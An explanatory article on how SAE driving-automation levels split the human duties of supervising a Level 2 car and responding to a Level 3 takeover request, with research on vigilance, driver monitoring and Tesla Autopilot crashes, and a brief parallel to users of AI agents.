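# Watching an automated system versus answering its requests for help: two human duties in driving automation and AI agents

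## How driving automation divides the work between person and car

Driving automation uses hardware and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle on a sustained basis. The work left to the person varies widely. A driver on a motorway may switch on lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, together with a cruise control that keeps a gap to the car in front. The driver then has little steering or pedal work to do but must keep watching the road, because the car will not react to everything on it. In a motorway traffic jam, a person whose car does all of the driving at low speed may read and need not look out for hazards until the car alerts them, when they must take over.

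The first person has to watch the automated system, while the second has to respond to its requests for help, and the two jobs can go wrong in different ways. An onlooker might not see the difference, because both people sit behind a steering wheel that moves by itself.

Users of AI agents now face the same choice. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that works on a task by using tools, for example to run commands or browse the web. An agent may work for hours, and its user must either watch it the whole time or do something else and rely on it to stop and ask when it needs help.

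The usual vocabulary for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 from SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts. SAE issued the first version in January 2014, largely adopting a scheme that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before and adding one level at the top. The standard began as a common set of technical terms and later expanded to cover the human roles, according to a tenth-anniversary history, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024). SAE wrote the 2021 edition, which is still current, with the International Organization for Standardization. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards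 institute DIN.

### The driving task and its parts

The driving task, which SAE International calls the "dynamic driving task", is the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It includes tactical effort, such as choosing a speed, checking mirrors and deciding whether to overtake, and operational effort, the small, split-second corrections to steering and braking that a practised driver makes without thinking. It excludes what SAE calls strategic decisions, which are about whether to travel, where to go and by what route, so a navigation app that picks the roads automates none of the driving task.

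SAE lists six parts of the driving task:

1. steering;
2. accelerating and braking;
3. monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
4. carrying out that response;
5. planning manoeuvres;
6. making the vehicle conspicuous to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

Monitoring the surroundings and carrying out the response together make up "object and event detection and response", or event detection and response for short. Suppose a plank falls off a lorry ahead. The driver has to notice it, recognise that it is a plank and not a sheet of newspaper, judge that the next lane is free, and steer round it. The last step, steering, is probably the easiest. A system can hold a lane very well and still fail at any of the earlier steps.

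Even lane centring needs some detection, since the system has to find the edges of the lane. SAE International therefore credits the simpler systems with limited event detection and response, tied to the steering or speed control they perform. The driver has to handle the other events, which these systems cannot recognise or respond to. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, told Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's magazines, soon after the 2021 edition came out that complete event detection and response was the tough part of the technical challenge. She said engineers could automate steering and speed, but not yet with complete detection. Her committee also gave up on trying to show this part of driving in a simple graphic for the public.

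Only sustained work counts as driving automation. SAE excludes automatic emergency braking from its levels because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Conventional cruise control does not qualify either, because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does and so does not respond to outside events.

### Operating conditions, fallback and the safe stop

Manufacturers design each system for particular operating conditions, which SAE International calls its "operational design domain". These can include types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and a geographical boundary. SAE's examples include a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a lorry that carries parts by day along set roads from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

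It can be hard to tell exactly where these conditions end. SAE describes a motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. Where the paint is worn over a short stretch, the system uses other information, such as a digital map or the path of the car ahead, and nothing changes for the person inside. The lines later disappear for longer, and the system alerts the person to take over.

SAE International uses the term "fallback" for what a person or a system does after the vehicle leaves its operating conditions or a fault prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving task. A person who performs the fallback may keep driving. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the vehicle to a stable, stopped state, which SAE calls a "minimal risk condition," to lower the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

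SAE gives an example of each outcome. In the first, a car that drives itself in motorway jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and steers round the scene, so the car does not need to stop. In the second, a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

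A safe stop is safer than continuing to drive but still carries some risk, so SAE's phrase "minimal risk" is more accurate. Depending on the fault and the place, the vehicle may leave the active lanes, return to a depot, or stop in its current lane.

A system can be able to drive without being able to perform the fallback. Wendling gave Brooke and Visnic the example of a car that can sense a failure and pull over by itself, but only where there is a shoulder, which some bridges lack. SAE classifies such a car as depending on a person for the fallback, however rarely the person is needed. Some cars will also brake to a halt in their lane if the person never answers the alert. SAE treats this as a last resort, separate from fallback, and does not count it when assigning a level.

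### The six levels

The level depends on who does each of these jobs. "Fallback-ready user" in the table is SAE's term for the person who may stop watching while a Level 3 system drives but must remain able to take over.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers, accelerates and brakes | Who detects and responds to events | Who performs the fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
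| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 system does both at once. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, is the common example of Level 1. At these two levels, "driver" in the events column means that the driver detects whatever the system cannot. "Unlimited" at Level 5 means that the system could drive on any road, in any conditions, that a typically skilled driver could reasonably handle, so a flooded road or a white-out would still stop it.

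The biggest change for the person comes between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2 the person drives with the system's help, but from Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task while it is on. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that this frees the person in the driver's seat to do other things. She said the committee was trying to draw "a very bright line" between the two levels, and she rejected the label "Level 2-plus", which some suppliers use for their more capable products. A car that does all the driving but sometimes makes mistakes, so that the person must keep paying attention, is a Level 2 car.

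Even below that line, a car can do a lot. Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro can take a car through city streets from its starting point to its destination. Mercedes classes it as Level 2, so the driver must pay attention, keep hands on the wheel and take over when necessary (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*). Above the line, Volkswagen has begun testing a Level 3 system in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce what it calls an "eyes-off" system on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). The familiar example of Level 4 is the driverless Waymo car, and Božović (2026) starts from it to explain why Level 5 is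 so hard in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

SAE International warns against reading the level numbers as a ranking of sophistication. Airport shuttles that run on fixed, fenced-off courses have been Level 4 for decades, because little can get in their way. A Level 3 system that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to engineer, despite the lower number. The levels are also mutually exclusive, and SAE rules out fractions such as 2.5, which would make it unclear who is supposed to do what.

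A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, not to the car as a whole. One car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, and its owner may use all of them on one journey. The owner drives to the motorway, watches the road while the assistant steers, and stops watching when the jam system takes over in heavy traffic. When the jam clears, the car alerts the owner, who becomes the driver again. At the destination, the owner gets out and the car parks itself. The person's job can therefore change several times within an hour, and they have to know at each moment which feature is on.

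### A role the person keeps while neglecting it

A level describes the role that the system's designers expect of the person, whatever the person actually does. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control, who still has the driver's role but is neglecting it. Similarly, someone who falls asleep at the wheel while a Level 3 system drives remains the fallback-ready user, although they can no longer respond to an alert. A system also keeps the level it was designed for. A prototype that its maker intends as Level 4 is a Level 4 system even while a test driver supervises every mile, and a Level 5 system would remain Level 5 even if it met one road it could not handle.

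SAE holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively identify a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on its knowledge of the design and testing, and is expected to tell users about the system's limits, for instance in the owner's manual. A company could therefore overstate its system's level. In the interview with Brooke and Visnic, Wendling said that a firm selling a Level 2 system as Level 3 would expose itself to serious liability and that its competitors would probably call it out. Neither deterrent involves an inspection of the system. The standard imposes no requirements and does not indicate whether a system is safe. Its terms are technical, and a word such as "driver" may mean something else in law.

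It makes sense to define roles by what is expected of people, because otherwise a driver could escape the duty to watch by not watching, and nobody would hold that duty at the moment of a crash. But this definition assumes that people can do what is expected of them. Only experiments and experience on the road can show whether people can watch a nearly faultless system for an hour, or put down a book and drive safely a few seconds later.

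## What the standard asks at Level 2 and at Level 3

The instruction "keep an eye on it" could mean watching the road for an hour or looking up when something beeps. SAE International's J3016 distinguishes these two jobs with four defined terms: monitor, supervise, receptivity and fallback-ready user.

### Four kinds of monitoring

In J3016, SAE International defines monitoring as the sensing and processing of data in real time, by a person or a machine, to operate a vehicle or support its operation. It recognises four kinds of monitoring, which differ in what is being monitored.

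| Object of the monitoring | Who does it at Level 2 | Who does it at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Sensors in the car, if the maker fits them | Sensors in the car, if the maker fits them |
| The driving environment | Driver, with limited help from the system | System |
| The vehicle's condition | Driver, by noticing faults | Fallback-ready user, by noticing evident faults |
| The automation's performance | Driver | System |

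Monitoring the user means checking whether the person is doing the job the level gives them, for instance with a camera pointed at the driver's face. SAE International considers this most useful at Levels 2 and 3. Experience with Level 1 features has not shown much misuse, and from Level 4 up the car can stop itself safely whatever the person is doing.

A driver can monitor the driving environment, one of the six parts of the driving task, without watching the road at every instant. People in ordinary cars look away briefly to tune the radio or adjust the heating, and SAE International still counts them as monitoring if they check the road often enough to drive competently. It gives no figure for "often enough". At 100 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres during a two-second look at the radio. Looking away for that long is probably harmless on an empty motorway and dangerous behind a braking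 lorry.

SAE International illustrates vehicle monitoring with a faulty brake that pulls a car slightly to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2, the driver notices the drift and either corrects it or switches the feature off. At Level 3, the person still has to handle vehicle faults, but only those obvious enough to draw their attention. A Level 4 system has to recognise the pull, correct it and limp to a safe stop.

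Monitoring the automation's performance means judging whether the system is doing its share of the driving properly, for example by checking that adaptive cruise control is keeping a sensible gap through a bend. From Level 3 up, the system monitors its own performance.

### Supervision

SAE International defines supervision as what a driver does, while a Level 1 or Level 2 feature is on, to monitor the feature, respond to its inappropriate actions and do the rest of the driving task. Monitoring is therefore only part of supervision. If cruise control lets the gap to the car ahead shrink in a bend, a driver who notices has monitored the feature but must also brake to supervise it.

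The supervising driver does not have to be at the wheel. In one of SAE International's examples, the driver gets out near a parking space and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. The car does all the steering and braking, but the driver is responsible for watching for hazards. When a dog runs into the car's path, the driver releases the button and the car stops.

Under J3016, a Level 2 driver gets no notice period and must perform the whole driving task "immediately" whenever necessary. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview with Brooke and Visnic, Wendling applied this to Super Cruise, General Motors' Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Super Cruise drivers must be ready to take over with or without notice, for example when another car cuts in, because the system does not guarantee a warning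 when something goes wrong.

The duty is the same whether or not the driver has to hold the wheel, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification on Level 2 driving. ISO mostly avoids the term "hands-free", because "free" might suggest that drivers can use their hands for something else.

A Level 2 system can miss a hazard without having malfunctioned. SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes momentary lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. For example, a lane-centring system that fails to react to a plank on the road may be working as designed. J3016 also does not require a Level 2 system to switch off outside its operating conditions, so the driver has to judge whether the road and the weather suit it.

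The UN rules for Level 2 systems, available on EUR-Lex, divide the work in the same way. These systems assist the driver but never replace them, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle.

### Receptivity and the fallback-ready user

Receptivity is a person's ability to turn their attention reliably and appropriately to a stimulus. SAE International calls it an "aspect of consciousness" and distinguishes it from monitoring. An office worker can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored either. Similarly, a Level 3 user who notices a takeover request, the car's alert to take over driving, has been receptive but has not monitored anything. A driver using adaptive cruise control, however, has to watch both the road and the cruise control, and should not wait for an alert.

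Level 2 drivers also have a duty of receptivity. SAE International expects them to notice an evident breakage, such as a broken tie rod (part of the steering linkage). Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore removes the duty to supervise, keeps the duty of receptivity, and adds the takeover request to the things a person must respond to.

A fallback-ready user must be receptive, properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle. A twelve-year-old or a drunk adult might hear the alert, but neither could take over safely. SAE International also expects the fallback-ready user to respond to evident failures, such as a tyre blow-out, for which the system may give no alert. Someone outside the vehicle can be the fallback-ready user if they are able to drive it remotely.

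In return, the manufacturer must ensure that a Level 3 system runs only within its operating conditions, detects when it is about to leave them or has developed a fault, and alerts the person early enough for a proper response. The system must also hand over immediately if the person asks. SAE International lets a Level 4 system delay the handover, for instance in the middle of a tight bend, but a Level 3 system must not, because the person may have felt a fault that the system is not monitoring.

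The regulation on automated lane keeping from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, describes the activated system as "in primary control of the vehicle". SAE International avoids the word "control" where it can, because engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by it. Its standard, J3016, instead specifies who performs each part of the driving task.

### A crash scene at each level

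Suppose two cars have collided on a motorway and the police are sending traffic off at the next exit. SAE International uses nearly the same scene as an example of Level 3, and its definitions also determine what the human and the system would each have to do at Level 2.

At Level 2 the driver has to detect the scene. The car may slow for the queue ahead, but the driver cannot count on that and may hear no alert. Before the car reaches the scene, the driver has to see the flashing lights, work out what the officer's arm signals mean, decide to leave the motorway, and brake and steer. The time available starts when the lights come into view, whether or not the driver is looking.

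At Level 3 the system has to detect the scene, recognise that it cannot deal with it, and issue a takeover request. The car keeps driving while the person, who may have been reading, looks up, takes in the situation, decides whether to drive on or stop, and acts on that decision. According to SAE International, a Level 3 system can continue for "at least several seconds" after the alert, and in a similar example with a failed radar sensor the car slows down during those seconds. The person's deadline therefore depends on when the alert came. J3016 calls for sufficient time but does not specify how much.

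Several seconds' notice does not help the driver if a crash happens directly in front of the car. Wendling told SAE International that handing over the driving in an emergency "doesn't make sense", and that a Level 3 car has to manage every time-critical situation before it hands over. She noted that German law already reflected this. J3016 is consistent with her account, since it counts responses to sudden dangers as part of a system's normal operation. If a lorry jackknifes ahead, a Level 3 car has to brake or swerve before it issues a takeover request, whereas at Level 2 the driver has to respond.

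A Level 3 user who sees the flashing lights before the system alerts them may take over, but they have no duty to do so and may keep reading until the alert sounds. But if the system mistakes the crash scene for an ordinary queue and gives no alert, no one in the car is responsible for noticing.

### The two duties as chains

Each duty has two steps in sequence, and a hazard goes unhandled if either step fails. A hazard here is an event the car cannot handle without the person.

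Under supervision:

*share of hazards handled = chance that the driver notices × chance that the driver, having noticed, acts in time*

Under receptivity:

*share of hazards handled = chance that the system alerts × chance that the person, once alerted, responds in time*

These figures are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a supervising driver notices 60% of hazards and acts in time on 80% of those, and so handles 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of all hazards. Suppose also that a Level 3 system gives an alert for 90% of hazards and the person responds in time to 95% of the alerts. Together they handle 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%.

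Out of 100 hazards, the supervising driver fails on 52. The driver never notices 40 of these and notices the other 12 too late. Under receptivity, the person fails on 14 or 15. The system gives no alert for 10 of these, and the person answers the alert too late for the rest.

The two arrangements handle the same share of hazards when the alert rate times 0.95 equals 0.48, which gives an alert rate of about 51%. On these figures, a system that gave no alert for almost half of the hazards would still do as well as the supervising driver. But the result depends heavily on the driver. A driver who noticed 95% of hazards and acted in time on 80% of those would handle 76%, and the system would need an alert rate of 80% to match that.

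The chains also differ in who can improve them. Both steps of supervision depend on the driver, although good design can help. Under receptivity, the alert rate depends on the manufacturer, who can test it and raise it. This rate limits the share of hazards the person can handle. If the system gives alerts for 90% of hazards, a person who answers every alert in time still handles only 90%, so better training could add at most 4.5 percentage points to the 85.5%.

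### What the receptivity chain leaves out

The receptivity chain assumes that the person never handles a hazard without an alert, which is a little too harsh. They may feel a tyre burst or glance up at the right moment. A fuller version adds these cases:

*share handled = (alert rate × response rate) + (1 − alert rate) × chance that the person copes without an alert*

If that last chance is 20% (another invented figure), the total rises from 85.5% to 87.5%. The gain is small because few hazards in the example come without an alert. If 51% of hazards came with an alert, the gain would be almost 10 points.

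Hazards without an alert include silent failures, errors that the system does not detect and that give the person no obvious cue. SAE International counts "undiagnosed" automation errors among the events that someone or something must detect. At Level 2, the driver must detect them. At Level 3, the system takes over all event detection, so on a strict reading it must catch the errors that it has failed to diagnose. A driver who notices only 60% of hazards is a poor check on the system, but because the driver watches separately, they may see a stationary lorry that the car's camera has missed.

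The comparison also assumes that the same number of hazards reach the person at each level. A Level 3 system should need help less often, because it is supposed to handle every event in normal operation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that over the same roads a Level 2 car leaves 100 hazards to its driver and a Level 3 car leaves 20 to its user. The Level 2 driver would fail on 52 of the 100, while the Level 3 car and its user together would fail on about 3 of the 20.

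Severity could have the opposite effect. A hazard that arrives with no alert while the person is reading may well end worse than one a driver notices a second too late, but the chain counts each as one failure.

The alert rate and the response rate also affect each other. A manufacturer can raise the alert rate by having the system sound an alert at every unclear shadow, but people who get many needless alerts may become slower to answer them. Earlier alerts give people more time, but the system must issue them on weaker evidence. A person may also respond promptly but wrongly, for example by seizing the wheel within two seconds and steering the wrong way. This can happen whether the person is answering an alert or supervising the system.

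### Can anyone train for receptivity, or measure it?

One objection to describing receptivity as an "aspect of consciousness" is that the phrase is too vague to be of practical use. J3016 specifies no test for receptivity and no threshold for "reliably" or "appropriately". Its plainest example of an unreceptive person is someone who has fallen asleep, which does not help much in judging someone who is drowsy, wearing noise-cancelling headphones or arguing on the phone. A driving instructor can teach a learner to check the mirrors every few seconds, but it is harder to say what a Level 3 user should be taught to do while nothing is happening.

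In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA, a federation of motoring clubs, responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* by calling for the role of the "fallback user" to be transparent and harmonised across regulatory frameworks. This suggests that the role is not yet understood in the same way by everyone.

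The drafters' best answer is that J3016 is a classification and not a set of requirements, so its definition of receptivity only has to distinguish one role from another, and the fire alarm example does that well enough. Wendling told SAE International that the standard is "a convention" and compared it to a constitution, for which other committees fill in the detail. One of those committees had already published definitions for the human side of driving automation and was preparing guidance on driver monitoring.

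The definition is based on a person's ability to respond to a stimulus, which researchers can test without a theory of consciousness. They can give people something to read, sound an unexpected alert, and record who looks up and how fast. Enough of these trials would yield the response rate in the receptivity chain. People can also practise by learning what the alert sounds like and what to check first when they look up.

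ISO has since included receptivity in its account of driver readiness, which it defines as the driver's current ability to take over some or all of the driving task safely. It divides readiness into availability, engagement in the driving task and the intention to intervene. Availability includes receptivity, alertness and "motoric state", meaning whether the person is physically able to act. Separating these is useful because someone with a laptop on their knees may be wide awake and quick to notice an alert, yet badly placed to steer. But ISO wrote the specification for Level 2, and set no technical requirements in it.

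Trials measure how people respond on average, but a car has to assess whether the person in the seat is receptive now. It cannot test this by sounding a takeover request every minute, so it has to rely on outward signs such as closed eyes.

Supervision is no easier to measure. According to ISO, UN rules for Level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel call for a visual warning after the driver's hands have been off it for at most 15 seconds, and an audible one after at most 30. These limits apply to the driver's hands, which are only an indirect sign of attention. Wendling told SAE International that Tesla drivers could defeat such a check by hanging a counterweight on the steering wheel. ISO also cites a test-track study in which 21 of 76 participants hit an obstacle even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. Participants said they had not reacted because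 they trusted the car to avoid a collision.

The charge of vagueness therefore does not count against receptivity in particular, and the definition still distinguishes the roles. But it is too vague to tell the person in the seat what to do. Someone who buys a Level 3 car needs to know whether they may wear headphones or watch a film, and how many seconds they will have when the alert sounds. J3016 leaves those answers to manufacturers and lawmakers, so two companies could sell Level 3 cars and give their customers different answers.

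## How well people watch a car that steers itself

A supervising driver can act only on what they notice, so the Level 2 duty depends on how well people watch a car when they seldom have to intervene. Psychologists were studying this kind of watching decades before cars could steer themselves, and found that people get worse at it the longer they watch. Field studies and crash investigations have since shown how drivers behave on real roads, where phones can also distract them.

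### What a long watch does to attention

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The operators searched their screens for small blips during long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Workload Transition* reports that they missed more blips as the watch went on, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard.

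Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the clock test. A hand moved round a dial in single steps, and volunteers had to report its occasional double steps. They caught fewer as time passed, a drop that was clear after the first half hour and that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes how Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent it. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that warnings in a car owner's manual, which also urge attention, may not keep drivers alert.

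A falling detection rate can have several causes, and signal detection theory separates two of them. The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence, usually more for a real signal than for an ordinary event. The watcher reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for signals and the average for ordinary events, in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from the share of signals people catch (the hit rate) and the share of ordinary events they wrongly report (the false-alarm rate):

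*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In an invented example, a watcher starts with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. An hour later the hit rate is 60%. If false alarms have dropped to 3%, d′ is still about 2.1, so the watcher can tell signals apart as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. If false alarms are still at 10%, d′ has fallen to about 1.5, so the watcher has become worse at telling signals from ordinary events.

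Both the reluctant watcher and the less sensitive one would brake late for a car ahead. The reluctant watcher would see a dark shape in the lane but wait to be sure that it was a car, while the less sensitive one could not tell the shape from a shadow.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the decrement comes from a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion for responding. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity in a wide variety of tasks. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many modern tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. A false-alarm rate that starts near zero cannot fall much further, so a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. They asked people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures from a stream of words, and for one group they added the names of other creatures as lures. They compared only the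 responses to targets and lures, and found that people had become more reluctant to respond but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate accept that the measure can mislead in this way, but think it goes too far to dismiss sensitivity loss in all vigilance tasks.

Another, simpler explanation is that people stop paying attention for a while. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of lost sensitivity. This explanation probably matters most for driving, because a bored driver, unlike a volunteer in a laboratory, can pick up a phone.

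### Rare signals and reliable machines

People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, volunteers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disk, depending on the condition. When larger disks were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and made fewer false alarms. Klein and Feltmate describe one likely reason, which is that people start by overestimating how often signals will come, then cut back their reports to match the true rate.

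This is a problem for anyone improving a Level 2 system, because each improvement makes the hazards left to the driver rarer. A driver who has not had to intervene for a thousand miles has good reason to expect not to intervene in the next one. The improvement may still be worthwhile. Suppose a software update halves the hazards faced by the invented driver from the previous section, who handled 48 of 100 and failed on 52. If the driver becomes less watchful and handles only 20% of the remaining 50, the failures fall to 40. But if the update removes only 30 hazards, leaving 70, and the driver's performance drops just as far, the failures rise to 56.

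Automation complacency is a related problem, in which people check a machine too little because they trust it to work. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which develops over a long watch, complacency can affect a driver in the first minute of a trip.

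The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described how automation puts people in this position in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed process plants and flight decks. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. But even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge therefore called it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults and said an automatic alarm had to do it. Someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not watch equipment closely after it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

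"Impossible" seems too strong for driving. In the laboratory studies, detection declined but did not collapse, and a driver on a motorway has more to look at than someone watching a steady dial. Klein and Feltmate themselves urge caution in applying laboratory results to real situations. Bainbridge's example of the log, however, has a close parallel in cars.

### A month with a car that steers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have studied volunteers who drive Level 2 cars for about a month. One study used Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were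 also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

In a later study, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated the lane centring and then the attention reminders during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Volvo's Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Drivers in the first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. Drivers in the third group, which had both updates, did not become more distracted over the month, but they were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

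The new reminders may not explain the third group's stability. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said the team could not be sure that the software explained the differences between groups. By the time of the third group, the researchers had also begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on highways.

Research on other makers' systems has produced similar findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites on-road studies in which drivers using Level 2 systems looked away for longer at a time than manual drivers did. In driving generally, looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). Lane centring makes the car less likely to drift into the next lane during a two-second glance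 away, but the glance is no safer when the car has failed to detect something ahead.

These field studies probably cannot show how much distraction the automation itself causes. Drivers decide when to switch it on, and some may do so because the road is quiet or because they want to answer a message.

### How a car checks on its driver

Carmakers use driver monitoring to try to keep people watching. A sensor detects some sign of attention, and a timer runs whenever that sign is missing. When the timer reaches a threshold, the car issues a reminder. If the driver does not respond, the reminders become more urgent, and eventually the car slows down or locks the driver out of the feature. The table compares a system that relies on steering torque (turning force on the wheel) with one that relies on a camera. IIHS describes the Tesla system, and NTSB describes the Ford one.

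| Step | 2020 Tesla Model 3, steering torque | 2022 Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode, camera |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of attention | Slight turning force on the wheel | Eyes directed at the windscreen |
| Threshold | A short time without that force | More than 5 seconds looking elsewhere |
| First reminder | Icon, flashing blue light and written message | Visual warning, with a chime unless the driver is looking at the instruments |
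| What satisfies the system | Nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or toggling a dial | Usually, looking at the windscreen for 0.2 seconds |
| Escalation | More visual and audible alarms | Continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel |
| Last resort | Car stops; no Autopilot for the rest of the trip | Car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines |

A camera comes closer to measuring attention than a torque sensor does, but Ford's timer restarts after any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore keep looking away for five seconds and glancing up for 0.2 without ever getting an alert, while watching the road about 4% of the time.

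### Learning to answer the reminder

A second IIHS and AgeLab study recorded how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to Tesla's torque reminders over one month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel.

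Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers let the timer run out more often but reset it faster. As they learned how the reminders worked, they also looked away more, took both hands off the wheel more and did more unrelated things during alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. They let go of the wheel sooner after an alert stopped, too. IIHS president David Harkey attributed this to training, saying that drivers who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do just that. Bainbridge described a similar problem with operators who keep logs, since they can write down readings without noticing what they are.

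These drivers had in effect replaced supervision with receptivity, waiting for a prompt and then answering it. That is reasonable at Level 3, but a Level 2 attention reminder means only that the car has not registered the driver lately. It gives no information about the road, and it comes as readily on an empty road as behind a stationary lorry. A driver could answer every reminder within a second and still miss every hazard that was not in view when they looked up.

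Level 2 cars often have separate collision warnings, but these do not make up for a driver's lapses in attention. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of automatic braking to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a bridge or a sign for a car and trigger unnecessary braking.

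The number of alerts in the Tesla study overstates inattention, because about half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough. Only 72 alerts, about 2% of the total, escalated. Sixteen of these ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. The study therefore does not show that everyone stops watching, and with 14 participants, one unusual person can distort the averages. The extra glances away from the road are stronger evidence of inattention, because they do not depend on the torque sensor.

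### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these collisions killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it would have been visible for at least ten. It would have been visible for two to five seconds in 42 crashes and for less than two seconds in only eight. Investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before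 impact.

The figures cover only drivers who crashed, not those who saw the hazard and braked in time, so they can't be used to estimate what share of Autopilot users were inattentive. The investigation does show that Tesla's test of engagement was too easy to pass, because drivers who were passing it crashed into things they could have seen for several seconds.

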